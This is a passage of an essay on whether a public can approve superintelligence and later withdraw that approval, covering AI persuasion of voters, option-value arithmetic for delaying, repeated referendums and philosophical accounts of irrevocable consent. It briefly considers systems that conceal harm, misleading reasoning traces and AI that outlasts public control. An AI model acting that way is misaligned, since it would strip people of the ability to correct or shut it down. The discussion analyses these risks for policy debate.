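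The later history of the office supports his point. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome, and gave up the post only when he chose to. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and it took his assassination to remove him. The law did not restrain either man once his soldiers were loyal to him rather than to the Senate.

Rost considers the objection that he has assumed his conclusion by applying democratic standards to a system defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions such as courts and central banks. This shows that the standards can be met, but it doesn't show that a real system would be as hard to assess as the one he imagines. He acknowledges that better tools for interpreting AI might solve part of the problem.

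The argument also applies more strongly to the decision to withdraw approval than to carrying it out. People can cut off a system's electricity without understanding the system, but they need some understanding of it to judge whether it is harming them and whether it is concealing that harm.

### Whether the vote itself stays free

Voters deciding whether to withdraw their approval of superintelligent systems might rely on those same systems for advice. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

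In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. The models persuaded mainly by filling their answers with facts and claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A small effect could decide a close vote. If 54 per cent of voters favoured withdrawal, and AI systems talked to half of them and changed the minds of one in six of those they talked to, support would fall to 49.5 per cent.

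Real campaigns seldom change minds so easily. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate at zero. Voters can ignore a campaign, unlike participants who have agreed to a conversation as part of an experiment. But Kalla and Broockman did find some effects in votes on ballot measures, where party loyalty gives people less guidance. A referendum on withdrawal would resemble such a vote. Voters who consulted an AI system every day would also be much easier to reach than people who avoid canvassers.

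Supporters of withdrawal could use AI too, but that would restore the balance only if their systems were as good as their opponents'. If the most persuasive system was the one at risk of losing approval, its owners could let only opponents of withdrawal use it.

False content could do damage even if it convinced nobody. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that plausible material is becoming far easier to produce than to check. In January 2024, AI-generated calls imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. In a campaign full of such material, voters might stop believing even true reports of harm, and a majority for withdrawal might never form.

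### Publics abroad and rival systems

Most people affected by a superintelligent system would live outside the country that deployed it. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the United States approved superintelligence, the other 96 per cent would have no vote on whether to approve it or withdraw that approval. They could press their own governments to restrict trade or withhold parts for chips, but this leverage would shrink if the deploying country came to need less from abroad.

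Other states might still be the stronger party that Acemoglu's argument requires. If several countries had superintelligent systems of similar strength, each could deter the others from using theirs without restraint. Within a country, several companies might check one another in the same way. Rost, whose analysis assumes a single system, accepts that several systems with different goals could reduce both the risk of domination and the damage if one of them failed.

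Rivals would have to stay evenly matched, however, and a lead of a few months might upset the balance if the leading system sped up the development of its successor. Rivals would also have little reason to protect each other's voters. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other throughout the Cold War, but the United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Rivalry could also make withdrawal less likely, since a public that switched off its own systems would leave its country exposed to its rivals' systems.

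### Doubts that such power will arise

Some critics think these worries rest on a false picture of AI. A reply in Persuasion to Andrea Miotti's call for a ban denies that machines will improve themselves without limit or develop goals of their own. It argues that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, and that almost every process of improvement eventually levels off. It also points out that users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works.

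Reading that reasoning may not reveal much, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list reasoning traces that misstate how a model reached its answer as a limitation of current AI. The argument that progress may level off is stronger, because nobody knows where improvement will stop. If it stopped soon, AI might never become able to resist the public.

The argument about goals applies only to a system that resists because of its own goals. A ruler who wanted to ignore a vote would need obedient systems that could replace his soldiers and officials, and a company replacing its workforce would need only cheap and competent ones. Neither would need runaway self-improvement or machines with their own aims.

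## Why a refusal can be revised more easily than an approval

Dependence on superintelligence, surviving copies of it and shifts in power make it hard to withdraw an approval. A country that refuses superintelligence avoids most of these problems for as long as the refusal holds, and can vote again next year from much the same position. People who favour a ban sometimes conclude that a public in doubt should refuse, because it can revise a refusal but not an approval.

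The argument has four premises.

1. Nobody yet knows whether approval would turn out well or badly.
2. A public that waits will learn more about this before it decides again.
3. After waiting, it can still approve and get most of the benefit.
4. A public that approves and regrets it cannot withdraw cheaply.

If all four hold, a public may do better to refuse for now, even if it expects approval to do more good than harm. Refusing is valuable here because the public can still approve later, so this argument doesn't support refusing permanently.

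### Option value

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for decisions about land. A government that preserves a valley can still dam it later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built the dam. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* that a government in this position should be more cautious about building than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest. Henry (1974) studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

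The proof covers all-or-nothing choices, and a vote on lifting a ban is close to one. The result is less certain to hold if the public can choose how much superintelligence to permit. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a counterexample that Larry Epstein published in 1980. A firm buys machinery now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery at the start, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and her co-authors argue that the genuine exceptions are rather special and probably don't matter much in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one of these exceptions arises when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period to consume more in another.

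### A worked example

Suppose that approval is worth +100 to a public if superintelligence turns out well, which has a probability of 0.8, and −200 if it turns out badly, which has a probability of 0.2. Refusing for good is worth 0. Approving now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40,

so on average approval beats a permanent refusal. Now suppose that the public waits for one period, finds out which case holds, and approves only if it is the good one. The delay reduces the value of everything that follows to 90 per cent. Waiting is then worth

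0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 72.

If the public waited and learned nothing, it would approve later at the same odds, and waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 40 = 36. The delay alone therefore lowers the value by 4. Learning which case holds adds 36, which is the option value in this example.

The comparison changes if the public can withdraw its approval. Suppose the public would notice the bad case and withdraw, with a total loss of L instead of 200. L includes the harm done before the withdrawal and the loss from giving the systems up. Approving now is then worth 80 − 0.2L, which is more than 72 if L is below 40. Immediate approval can therefore make sense even if withdrawal leaves some loss, but withdrawal has to reduce the loss by more than four fifths.

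Waiting can be worthwhile even if the public might not discover the bad case before it approves. If the chance of discovering it is q, waiting is worth 36 + 36q, which exceeds 40 when q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the bad case had a probability of only 1 per cent, approving now would be worth 97 and waiting about 89, so the public should approve at once. If the odds were as originally given but the bad case were worth −1,000, approving now would be worth −120 and waiting would still be worth 72.

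### What a public could learn by waiting

People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both in *Technology Speed Limits*. If the harms of superintelligence would appear only in use, a country that waited might learn nothing, and in the example it should then approve at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that a regulator limit how fast a company may expand a technology and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. In their model nobody can scale a technology back down, so expanding it slowly preserves the chance to stop while it is still small. This would help with superintelligence if the harm grew gradually with use, but much less if the first system past some threshold could do all of the damage.

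A pilot project is another way to learn without committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, includes the option of a limited trial at a limited cost. In the example, a trial that cost 10 and revealed which case held would make waiting worth 62, still well above 40. But unlike a trial of ordinary software, which a company can end whenever it likes, a trial of a superintelligent system might not stay limited.

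Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects researchers to learn most quickly after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Until it exists, they can study only weaker systems. After that, he expects very rapid progress on safety for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress from then on. He therefore suggests moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly. This is a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit development and so keep researchers in the earlier, slower stage. But although a country that built the system first would learn faster, it would find it harder to keep refusing deployment, because somebody could steal the weights and the owners would have a great deal to gain from deploying it.

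Nobody knows how much safety research would achieve in a given time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a period of rapid AI progress that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. To bring the monthly risk under a fixed limit, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, so the work needs about 17 months. The developer may finish up to a year late, which gives it 30 months in total. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the model assumes, no policy could meet both limits. The inputs are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not measurements, so the results mainly show how much depends on the unknown productivity of safety research.

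Biologists have successfully used a pause, a refusal they revised within a year. In mid-1974, a group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming work (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). But the microbiologists were few, largely knew what they needed to settle, and weren't racing to build a product worth billions.

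### Repeated votes

In the worked example, the public approves later only if the evidence is good. Real electorates make mistakes, and each refusal gives supporters of approval another attempt. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001 and its Treaty of Lisbon in 2008. They accepted each treaty in a second vote the following year, and the government didn't hold a third vote on either.

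Suppose superintelligence would turn out badly and each vote has a 10 per cent chance of approving it. Over ten independent votes, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If nobody can withdraw approval, the first approval is final, however many refusals came before it.

Successive votes are not fully independent, because mostly the same people vote in each, often for the same reasons. If nobody changed their mind, ten votes would have the same result as one and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The true figure lies between 10 per cent and the figure for independent votes. It may be nearer the higher figure if supporters can choose when to hold the vote, for example just after a medical breakthrough.

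The effect would be much weaker if withdrawing approval were as easy as giving it. If a country without superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of approving it at each vote, and a country with it had a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing approval, superintelligence would be legal about half the time in the long run. If the chance of withdrawal were 1 per cent, superintelligence would be legal about 91 per cent of the time.

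Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, among people who act at the same time. Suppose several people could each release a dangerous discovery, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each judges independently and some judge wrongly, so the most optimistic person decides for all. If each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, p is about 16 per cent, and with four people the chance is about one half. They note that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the action.

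"The Unilateralist's Curse" includes among its remedies a majority vote by everyone able to act, with all of them respecting the result. This lets the middle opinion decide instead of the most optimistic one. It doesn't work for repeated referendums, because each is already a majority vote and the problem comes from holding many. A country could instead require two successive votes in favour. If each vote had a 10 per cent chance of passing, this would reduce the probability of approval within ten votes from 65 to about 8 per cent. But the requirement would also block good proposals. If superintelligence would turn out well and a majority had a 60 per cent chance of recognising this at each vote, the chance that the first two votes would both pass is only 36 per cent.

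Persistence has often served good causes. Swiss men refused women the vote in a 1959 federal referendum but granted it in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied their peers may historically have done more good than harm, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to object to their whole argument. Repeated votes make a change more likely to pass, whether or not it is good. That is tolerable when a later majority can correct a mistake, but much more dangerous when the change is irreversible.

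### People who die during a delay

A refusal also has irreversible effects. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had produced cures in time. A later vote to end the refusal can't bring them back. Bostrom compares refusing to putting off a risky heart operation, since the patient may die of the disease while waiting for a better surgeon. The critic of a ban in Persuasion argues that whole societies might lack the tools to stop a pandemic or an asteroid because they had hampered AI development.

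Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because everyone would then keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97 per cent.

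Comparing approval with a permanent refusal leaves out option value. Bostrom then allows a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. A result below zero means no delay is worthwhile. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20 per cent, as in the worked example.

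| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if 2.5% of people die each year | Best delay if 0.75% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The middle column uses Bostrom's constant death rate of one person in 40 each year, which gives people 40 more years of life on average. The actual rate is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. It is lower because most people now alive will die decades from now. Bostrom's simple model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. The right-hand column corrects for this, though it slightly overstates the longer delays because people would grow older while they waited.

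Deaths therefore count against delay, and they are a good reason not to wait if safety research achieves nothing, but they don't remove the advantage of waiting where the risk is falling. The formula also counts only the interests of people now alive. In a reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that this is the correct standpoint. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, since extinction would prevent them from existing. Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead* as one of the people now alive. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65.

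Waiting harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they are least likely to live until a later one. A healthy majority could outvote them. People who lose a vote can usually hope to win a later one, but many of the old and the sick would die before it was held.

### Computing power that accumulates during a ban

Chips and training methods could keep improving while superintelligence was illegal. If available computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year ban. Bostrom warns that once the ban ended, developers might advance much faster and more dangerously than if there had been no ban. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

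In the worked example, this would make the bad case more likely. Suppose that waiting doubled its probability to 40 per cent. If the public still found out which case held before it approved, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54, still more than 40. The greater danger is that progress after the ban would be too fast for the public to find out in time.

Extra computing power can also make a late start safer. Gan shows that a developer who begins a year late with four times as much computing power can match the original pace of development using one eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Under one such policy, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13 per cent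 of it over five years. The policy works only if somebody stops the developer from using the spare computing power to go faster. A public that lifted a ban without such a rule would face the danger that Bostrom describes.

### Bans that nobody lifts

A refusal keeps an option open only if the public can use it later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work arguing that waiting counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act afterwards. In the worked example, suppose the public learns that superintelligence would turn out well but has only a probability k of getting the ban lifted. Waiting is then worth 72k, which is less than 40 if k is below about 56 per cent.

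A ban could last too long. One commenter on thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* doubted that any technology had ever had both the scientific consensus and the public support that the Statement requires, and expected the ban to last more or less forever. Bostrom compares a public that keeps postponing the launch to a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water too cold each time. He adds that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. This is a problem for supporters of a ban, because the most effective kind, a tightly enforced international agreement, would also be the hardest to end.

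Countries have lifted well-protected bans. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution, so repeal needed two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states, but the ban still ended after less than 14 years. Americans already knew they liked alcohol, though, whereas nobody would have experience of superintelligence. Italy, by contrast, still has no nuclear power, though two governments have tried to bring it back. The companies hoping to build superintelligence would have strong reasons to campaign against a ban, and they would be richer than the backers of alcohol or nuclear power were.

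Even an entrenched ban lasts only as long as enough people keep enforcing it. A public that had banned superintelligence for fifty years could therefore still lift the ban, though it would have missed large benefits by then. If the public had instead approved a superintelligent system and lost control of it, it might have no way to reverse that decision, because the system would not depend on anyone's continued support.

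### Countries that go ahead

If one country refuses superintelligence, another may build it anyway. According to thezvi, the AI policy writer Dean Ball objected that without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Ball thought a global body able to prevent this would be dangerous too.

The unilateralist's curse applies here because any capable country can decide for everyone. If five countries could build superintelligence and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so during the wait, the chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent. Suppose a country that had refused would then get half the benefits in the good case and suffer all the harm in the bad one, so that its outcome would be worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0 on average. Waiting would then be worth 0.59 × 72, or about 42, barely more than the 40 from approving now.

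Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. The leading country could therefore wait some months on its own and still be able to choose. A refusal of five or ten years would require every country that could build the system to agree. Without that agreement, a national vote against superintelligence decides only whether that country builds its own.

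The objection is strongest for a small country or one that is already behind, because its refusal would change little. It is weaker for a leading country. If a leading country stopped, its rivals would have less reason to hurry, and it would have more to offer them in return for an agreement. Approval would immediately end the chance of such an agreement and give its rivals a reason to race.

### The premises that matter most

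The asymmetry depends on how much the public learns while it waits, whether the losses from delay are limited, and how hard it is to withdraw approval. Deaths, accumulating computing power, entrenched bans and foreign rivals matter mainly because they reduce the benefits left when the public finally approves. In the worked example, waiting and approving tie at 40 if the delay halves later value.

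Several smaller failures can together produce the same result. Suppose that delay leaves 80 per cent of the later value instead of 90, that the public has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the bad case, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of getting the ban lifted when it wants to. Any one of these changes alone would leave waiting well ahead, but together they reduce its value to 0.8 × 0.8 × (80 − 0.5 × 40) = 38.4. Approving now is then slightly better, even though the public could never withdraw its approval.

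For superintelligence, the best evidence is on how hard it would be to withdraw approval, since removals of existing AI and of nuclear power give some guide. The evidence is weakest on how much a public would learn from a year of waiting, which nobody has measured. A public that refuses without funding safety research, or without deciding what evidence would change its mind, gives up much of the advantage that a refusal has over an approval.

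## Whether consent that cannot be withdrawn is consent

A patient with gangrene agrees to let a surgeon amputate her leg. If she regrets it a week later, nothing can bring the leg back, but her consent was still valid if she understood the operation and nobody forced her into it. A public might likewise approve superintelligence and then find that it can't undo the results. Anyone who denies that the public consented has to explain how its case differs from the patient's.

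The difference between a patient's consent to surgery and a public's approval of superintelligence may lie in what each permission allows. It can't lie in whether the effects are irreversible, because the effects of surgery are too. The patient allows one operation. She can change her mind until the surgeon begins, and once he has finished there is no permission left to withdraw. Suppose she had instead signed a paper letting him operate on her whenever he thought it wise, for the rest of her life, whatever she said later. If she told him to stop before a tenth operation, the paper would be poor evidence that she consented to it.

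So valid consent can have irreversible effects. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also create irrevocable authority.

### Mill's slave and the right to leave research

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote of a man who sells himself into slavery that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Society normally lets adults run their own lives, he argued, because a person's choice is evidence that what he chooses suits him, or that he can at least endure it. A man who stays in a hard job gives that evidence every day he turns up, but a slave's staying is not evidence because he cannot leave. By selling himself, he gives up all later use of his freedom, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide.

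Sneddon quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who thought the main point was to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. On that reading, the amputee's consent is valid because she still makes every later decision about her life, even though she has lost a leg.

Mill thought his reasons for rejecting voluntary slavery applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people with no freedom at all to back out. But he accepted that backing out can wrong others. Someone who has encouraged people to build their plans on his promise has new duties to them, which may be outweighed but can't be ignored. Germany's payments to its nuclear companies fit this view.

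Medical research has a similar rule. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a participant could end an experiment if continuing seemed physically or mentally impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal* points out that this right was much narrower than later versions. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, participants may now withdraw at any time without reprisal.

McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that participants can't give up their right to withdraw, even if they want to. McConnell notes that a person who has already completed a survey may still have an interest in leaving the study, because she has come to object to it on moral grounds and doesn't want to be complicit in it. A voter could have the same reason to withdraw approval of a system that had never harmed her, for example if her government was using it to oppress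 people abroad.

The more familiar reasons for the right to withdraw from a study also apply to voters. Participants know less than the researchers, and some risks become clear only once the study is under way. The right also places no burden on participants who are content, because they can stay.

### The case for letting people bind themselves

Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that participants may sometimes waive the right to leave. He imagines a study of a safe drug that raises blood oxygen. Participants take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that the researcher can't afford to lose anyone's results, so the study will go ahead only if everyone is guaranteed to stay. A rule that participants must always be free to leave would therefore prevent people who want to take part from doing so.

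Chwang argues that the power to give up a right is itself a freedom. Someone with a right to sleep late on Saturday can give it up by promising to help at a soup kitchen. If respect for people's choices is a reason to let them leave a study, it is also a reason to let them promise to stay. He answers the objection that waiving the right to leave is irreversible by comparing it to amputation. Because an amputation can't be undone, doctors make sure that the patient really wants it, and he thinks researchers could do the same with a waiver.

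Sometimes other people's safety depends on a promise not to withdraw. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* warns that a volunteer who leaves a study after researchers have infected her with a disease may put third parties at risk. Chwang also cites a proposal by Monique Spillman and Robert Sade that people who receive animal organs in trials should give up the right to withdraw from lifelong monitoring, because such an organ might carry an infection that could spread to others. The commitment would be permanent, but it would cover only monitoring.

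Chwang distinguishes his waivers from slavery because the participant gives up only a few freedoms, and only until the study ends. He concedes that if a study lasted people's whole lives and severely restricted what they could do, the right to leave it might be as inalienable as the right not to be a slave.

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), lectures he later worked into *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 3: Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg distinguished freedom, in the sense of having many options open, from the right to decide about one's own life. A person can use that right to close options, for example by giving away her money or agreeing to a psychological treatment that permanently removes some of her choices in exchange for something she values more. If she decides voluntarily and with full information, he argued, others must not stop her, even to protect her future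 freedom. He extended this to selling oneself into slavery. He also observed that people who regret a choice don't always wish someone had prevented it.

Feinberg sets a strict standard for voluntary choice, however. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the choice must be "voluntary enough", and that what counts as enough depends on how large and irreversible the possible harm is. Pressure, factual mistakes, poor reasoning and strong emotion all make a choice less voluntary. In his 1971 essay "Legal Paternalism", Feinberg suggested that a state might presume that no agreement to become a slave is voluntary, because the stakes are so high and the evidence is so uncertain.

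He also pointed out that declining to enforce a slavery contract is different from making such a contract a crime. Two people may still live as master and slave if both wish to, but the slave can leave, and the master has no defence if he locks her in. A legislature could likewise permit superintelligence but refuse to recognise any promise that the permission would last for ever.

Chwang and Mill therefore disagree less than they seem to, and they differ little about slavery. Chwang defends waivers that are limited in scope or time, and Mill accepted that daily life requires people to consent to some limits on their freedom. Feinberg is the one who rejects Mill's conclusion, but his argument covers only what people do with their own lives, where nobody else's important interests are at stake. That condition is hard to meet when a whole country decides.

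### Consent to the use of data

European law requires consent to be revocable in one field where AI companies already work, the use of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

The law's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that consent is not free if people can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. The same standard could be applied to a public that could end superintelligence only by losing its hospitals and electricity. Its original vote might still have been free, but nobody could treat the permission as free consent afterwards. The standard is demanding, because withdrawing from almost anything useful means losing something. Data protection law also applies it to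 agreements between individuals and organisations, not to national policy.

The rule is hard to apply once a model has been trained on someone's data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, explain that training leaves traces of people's data throughout a model's weights. A company can delete the original file, but removing its influence usually means retraining the model, which is slow and expensive and may still leave traces. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that AI developers very probably do not respect the right to withdraw.

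Medical researchers have the same difficulty with samples and records. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* quotes the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which lets people withdraw material from a biobank, but only from future use. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely and send around the world, much as people can copy a model's weights. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* recommends telling participants, before they consent, that researchers may be unable to retrieve data already shared.

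Under this advice, what has already happened counts as an irreversible effect, like the lost leg, and people should know about it beforehand. That works for a published article based on someone's records, but less well for a model that keeps producing new material from them. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of an actor who lends his voice to a system that reads audiobooks. The same model could later make his voice endorse a politician. If he withdraws his consent and the company keeps generating speech, he can fairly object to each new recording, even though nobody can reverse the training.

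Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. An organisation can sometimes rely on another, such as a legal duty or the need to protect someone's life. Supporters of superintelligence could similarly argue that a country had to approve it, perhaps because a hostile rival was about to build it. They might be right, but they would be relying on necessity rather than consent, and they would have to show that the necessity had existed and still did.

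### Lending authority and giving it away

Slavery and research concern individuals. Political philosophers have asked whether a whole people can hand over power for good.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that consent can be real even if it cannot be withdrawn. People who fear one another agree among themselves to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so he can't break the agreement, and his subjects can't take the power back just because they dislike how he uses it. But Hobbes held that nobody gives up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him, and that the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects. Even on this theory, the most favourable one for irrevocable approval, people would owe no obedience to a superintelligent system that threatened their lives.

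John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), treated political power as a trust. The people lend it to a legislature for certain purposes, above all to protect their lives, liberty and property, and may remove the legislature if they judge that it has betrayed them. But they can't take the power back while the government keeps its trust. Locke's view would support a public that withdrew its approval because the systems or their owners had harmed it. It would offer less support to a public that had merely changed its mind, which is also the public that the EU's recall power helps least.

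Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) argues that a people can appoint officials to carry out its decisions and dismiss them whenever it pleases, even if they haven't breached its trust. But it can't hand over the making of those decisions. Even if it agrees with what its ruler wants today, it can't agree in advance with whatever he will want in ten years. Likewise, voters can't agree in advance with a system's later decisions when nobody can predict them.

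The philosopher David Ellerman sorts these theories by the kind of contract they describe. Under a delegation contract, people lend authority to someone who governs in their name and answers to them, while under an alienation contract they transfer it and become his subjects. Both can begin with a vote, so the people's consent does not show which kind of contract they made. Defenders of slavery and absolute monarchy also appealed to consent. Ellerman (2024) concludes that an institution that in effect treats a person as a non-person is illegitimate even if she agreed to it. One of his examples is coverture, the old form of marriage in which the husband absorbed his wife's legal identity. Democratic countries abolished it even though brides had consented.

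Ellerman argues that such contracts promise something impossible, because people can't stop being responsible agents. An employee who commits a burglary on his employer's orders is still guilty, so he never handed over his power to decide. This argument is strong where people carry out a system's orders, as soldiers or officials would. It is weaker where machines do all the work, because nobody has promised to act as an instrument. People would still have to live under the machines' decisions, but an objection to that would have to rest on Locke's or Rousseau's reasons.

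The British Parliament has transferred power both revocably and permanently. It lent powers to a parliament in Northern Ireland, which it suspended in 1972, and it gave up its authority over India for good in 1947. Hardly anyone now thinks Britain should be able to take India back, so a permanent transfer of power isn't always wrong. But authority over India went to representatives of the people who had to live under it, whereas an irrevocable approval of superintelligence would take authority away from the people who had to live under the superintelligence.

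Feinberg offered the best counterexample. He imagined Canada's parliament voting unanimously, under its own rules, to join the United States as the fifty-first state. If foreign threats stopped the merger, Canadians could justly complain that outsiders had violated their country's right to govern itself. A state can therefore choose to end its own independence. But after the merger Canadians would presumably still vote for Congress and the president. They would share power with more people, whereas the subjects of a system that nobody could recall would have no power over it. Feinberg himself noted that the parts of a nation, unlike those of a body, are persons with their own rights, so a country can't dispose of its citizens as a patient disposes of her leg. Those who voted no raise a further problem about the limits of majority rule.

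### Tools under command and systems that govern

A public that approves superintelligence would permit both the release of the first system and the running of the systems afterwards. The release is a single act, and some of its effects would be as irreversible as an amputation. Somebody then has to keep deciding what the systems will do to the people around them, so running them is an ongoing relationship.

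A public that approves a system nobody can stop later is agreeing to let it keep making choices about people, even though defenders of irrevocable approval might argue that deployment is a single decision. Its approval is like a patient's consent to an implant that no surgeon can remove and that releases drugs into her blood whenever her doctor sends a signal. The operation takes an hour, but the doctor's control over her lasts for the rest of her life, so calling her consent "consent to surgery" leaves out most of what she agreed to.

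Whether the public can consent to superintelligence depends on who decides what the systems do. Suppose that the systems design medicines and run power stations, but do only what ministers or licensed companies tell them to. Voters can replace the ministers, and the legislature can change the licences or order the systems off. Authority over the systems is then delegated in the familiar way, and the public can consent to this even though closed firms and abandoned professions will not come back. If entrenchment later makes a shutdown expensive, the public still has a choice, though a worse one than it had at the start. If a shutdown becomes expensive enough, the public no longer has a real choice.

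Suppose that a system sets taxes, decides who gets which hospital treatment and hears criminal appeals, and that nobody may overrule it. If the public can end this arrangement, it has delegated a great deal of power. That may be foolish, but it is compatible with consent. If the public can't end it, it has given up its freedom permanently, as Mill's slave does. On Rousseau's and Ellerman's accounts, this approval would not be valid consent, however well the system governed. On Locke's account, it would bind people only while the system kept their trust, and they would need some means of removing the system if it didn't. Hobbes would accept the arrangement while the system protected its subjects.

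Two modern defenders of binding commitments, Chwang and Feinberg, provide little support for an irrevocable grant of governing power. Chwang wanted waivers to cover a small part of life for a limited time, but a permanent government covers most of life. Feinberg allowed people to surrender their own independence but not other people's. The arguments therefore support treating such a grant as something other than consent, though they still allow a public to consent to powerful tools with permanent effects.

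An AI system approved as a tool can start to govern without any new law. A health minister might accept 999 of a system's 1,000 recommendations because her staff checked them and agreed, and she would still be in command. But if she accepted them because nobody on her staff could tell a good recommendation from a bad one, the system would be making the decisions, even though the public had approved it only as an adviser.

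If the voters had agreed to permanent control by a company, they would have given away their authority just as surely as if they had given it to a machine, even if the company kept complete control of its AI systems.

### Whether continued use renews consent

An old approval might still count if people renew it every day by using the systems. Locke argued that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country tacitly consents to its laws, even someone who only travels on its roads. By the same reasoning, a patient who lets a superintelligent system read her scan would be consenting to the system again.

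David Hume answered Locke in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who spoke no foreign language and lived from day to day was free to leave his country. Hume compared this to saying that a man freely accepts a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, although others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he left.

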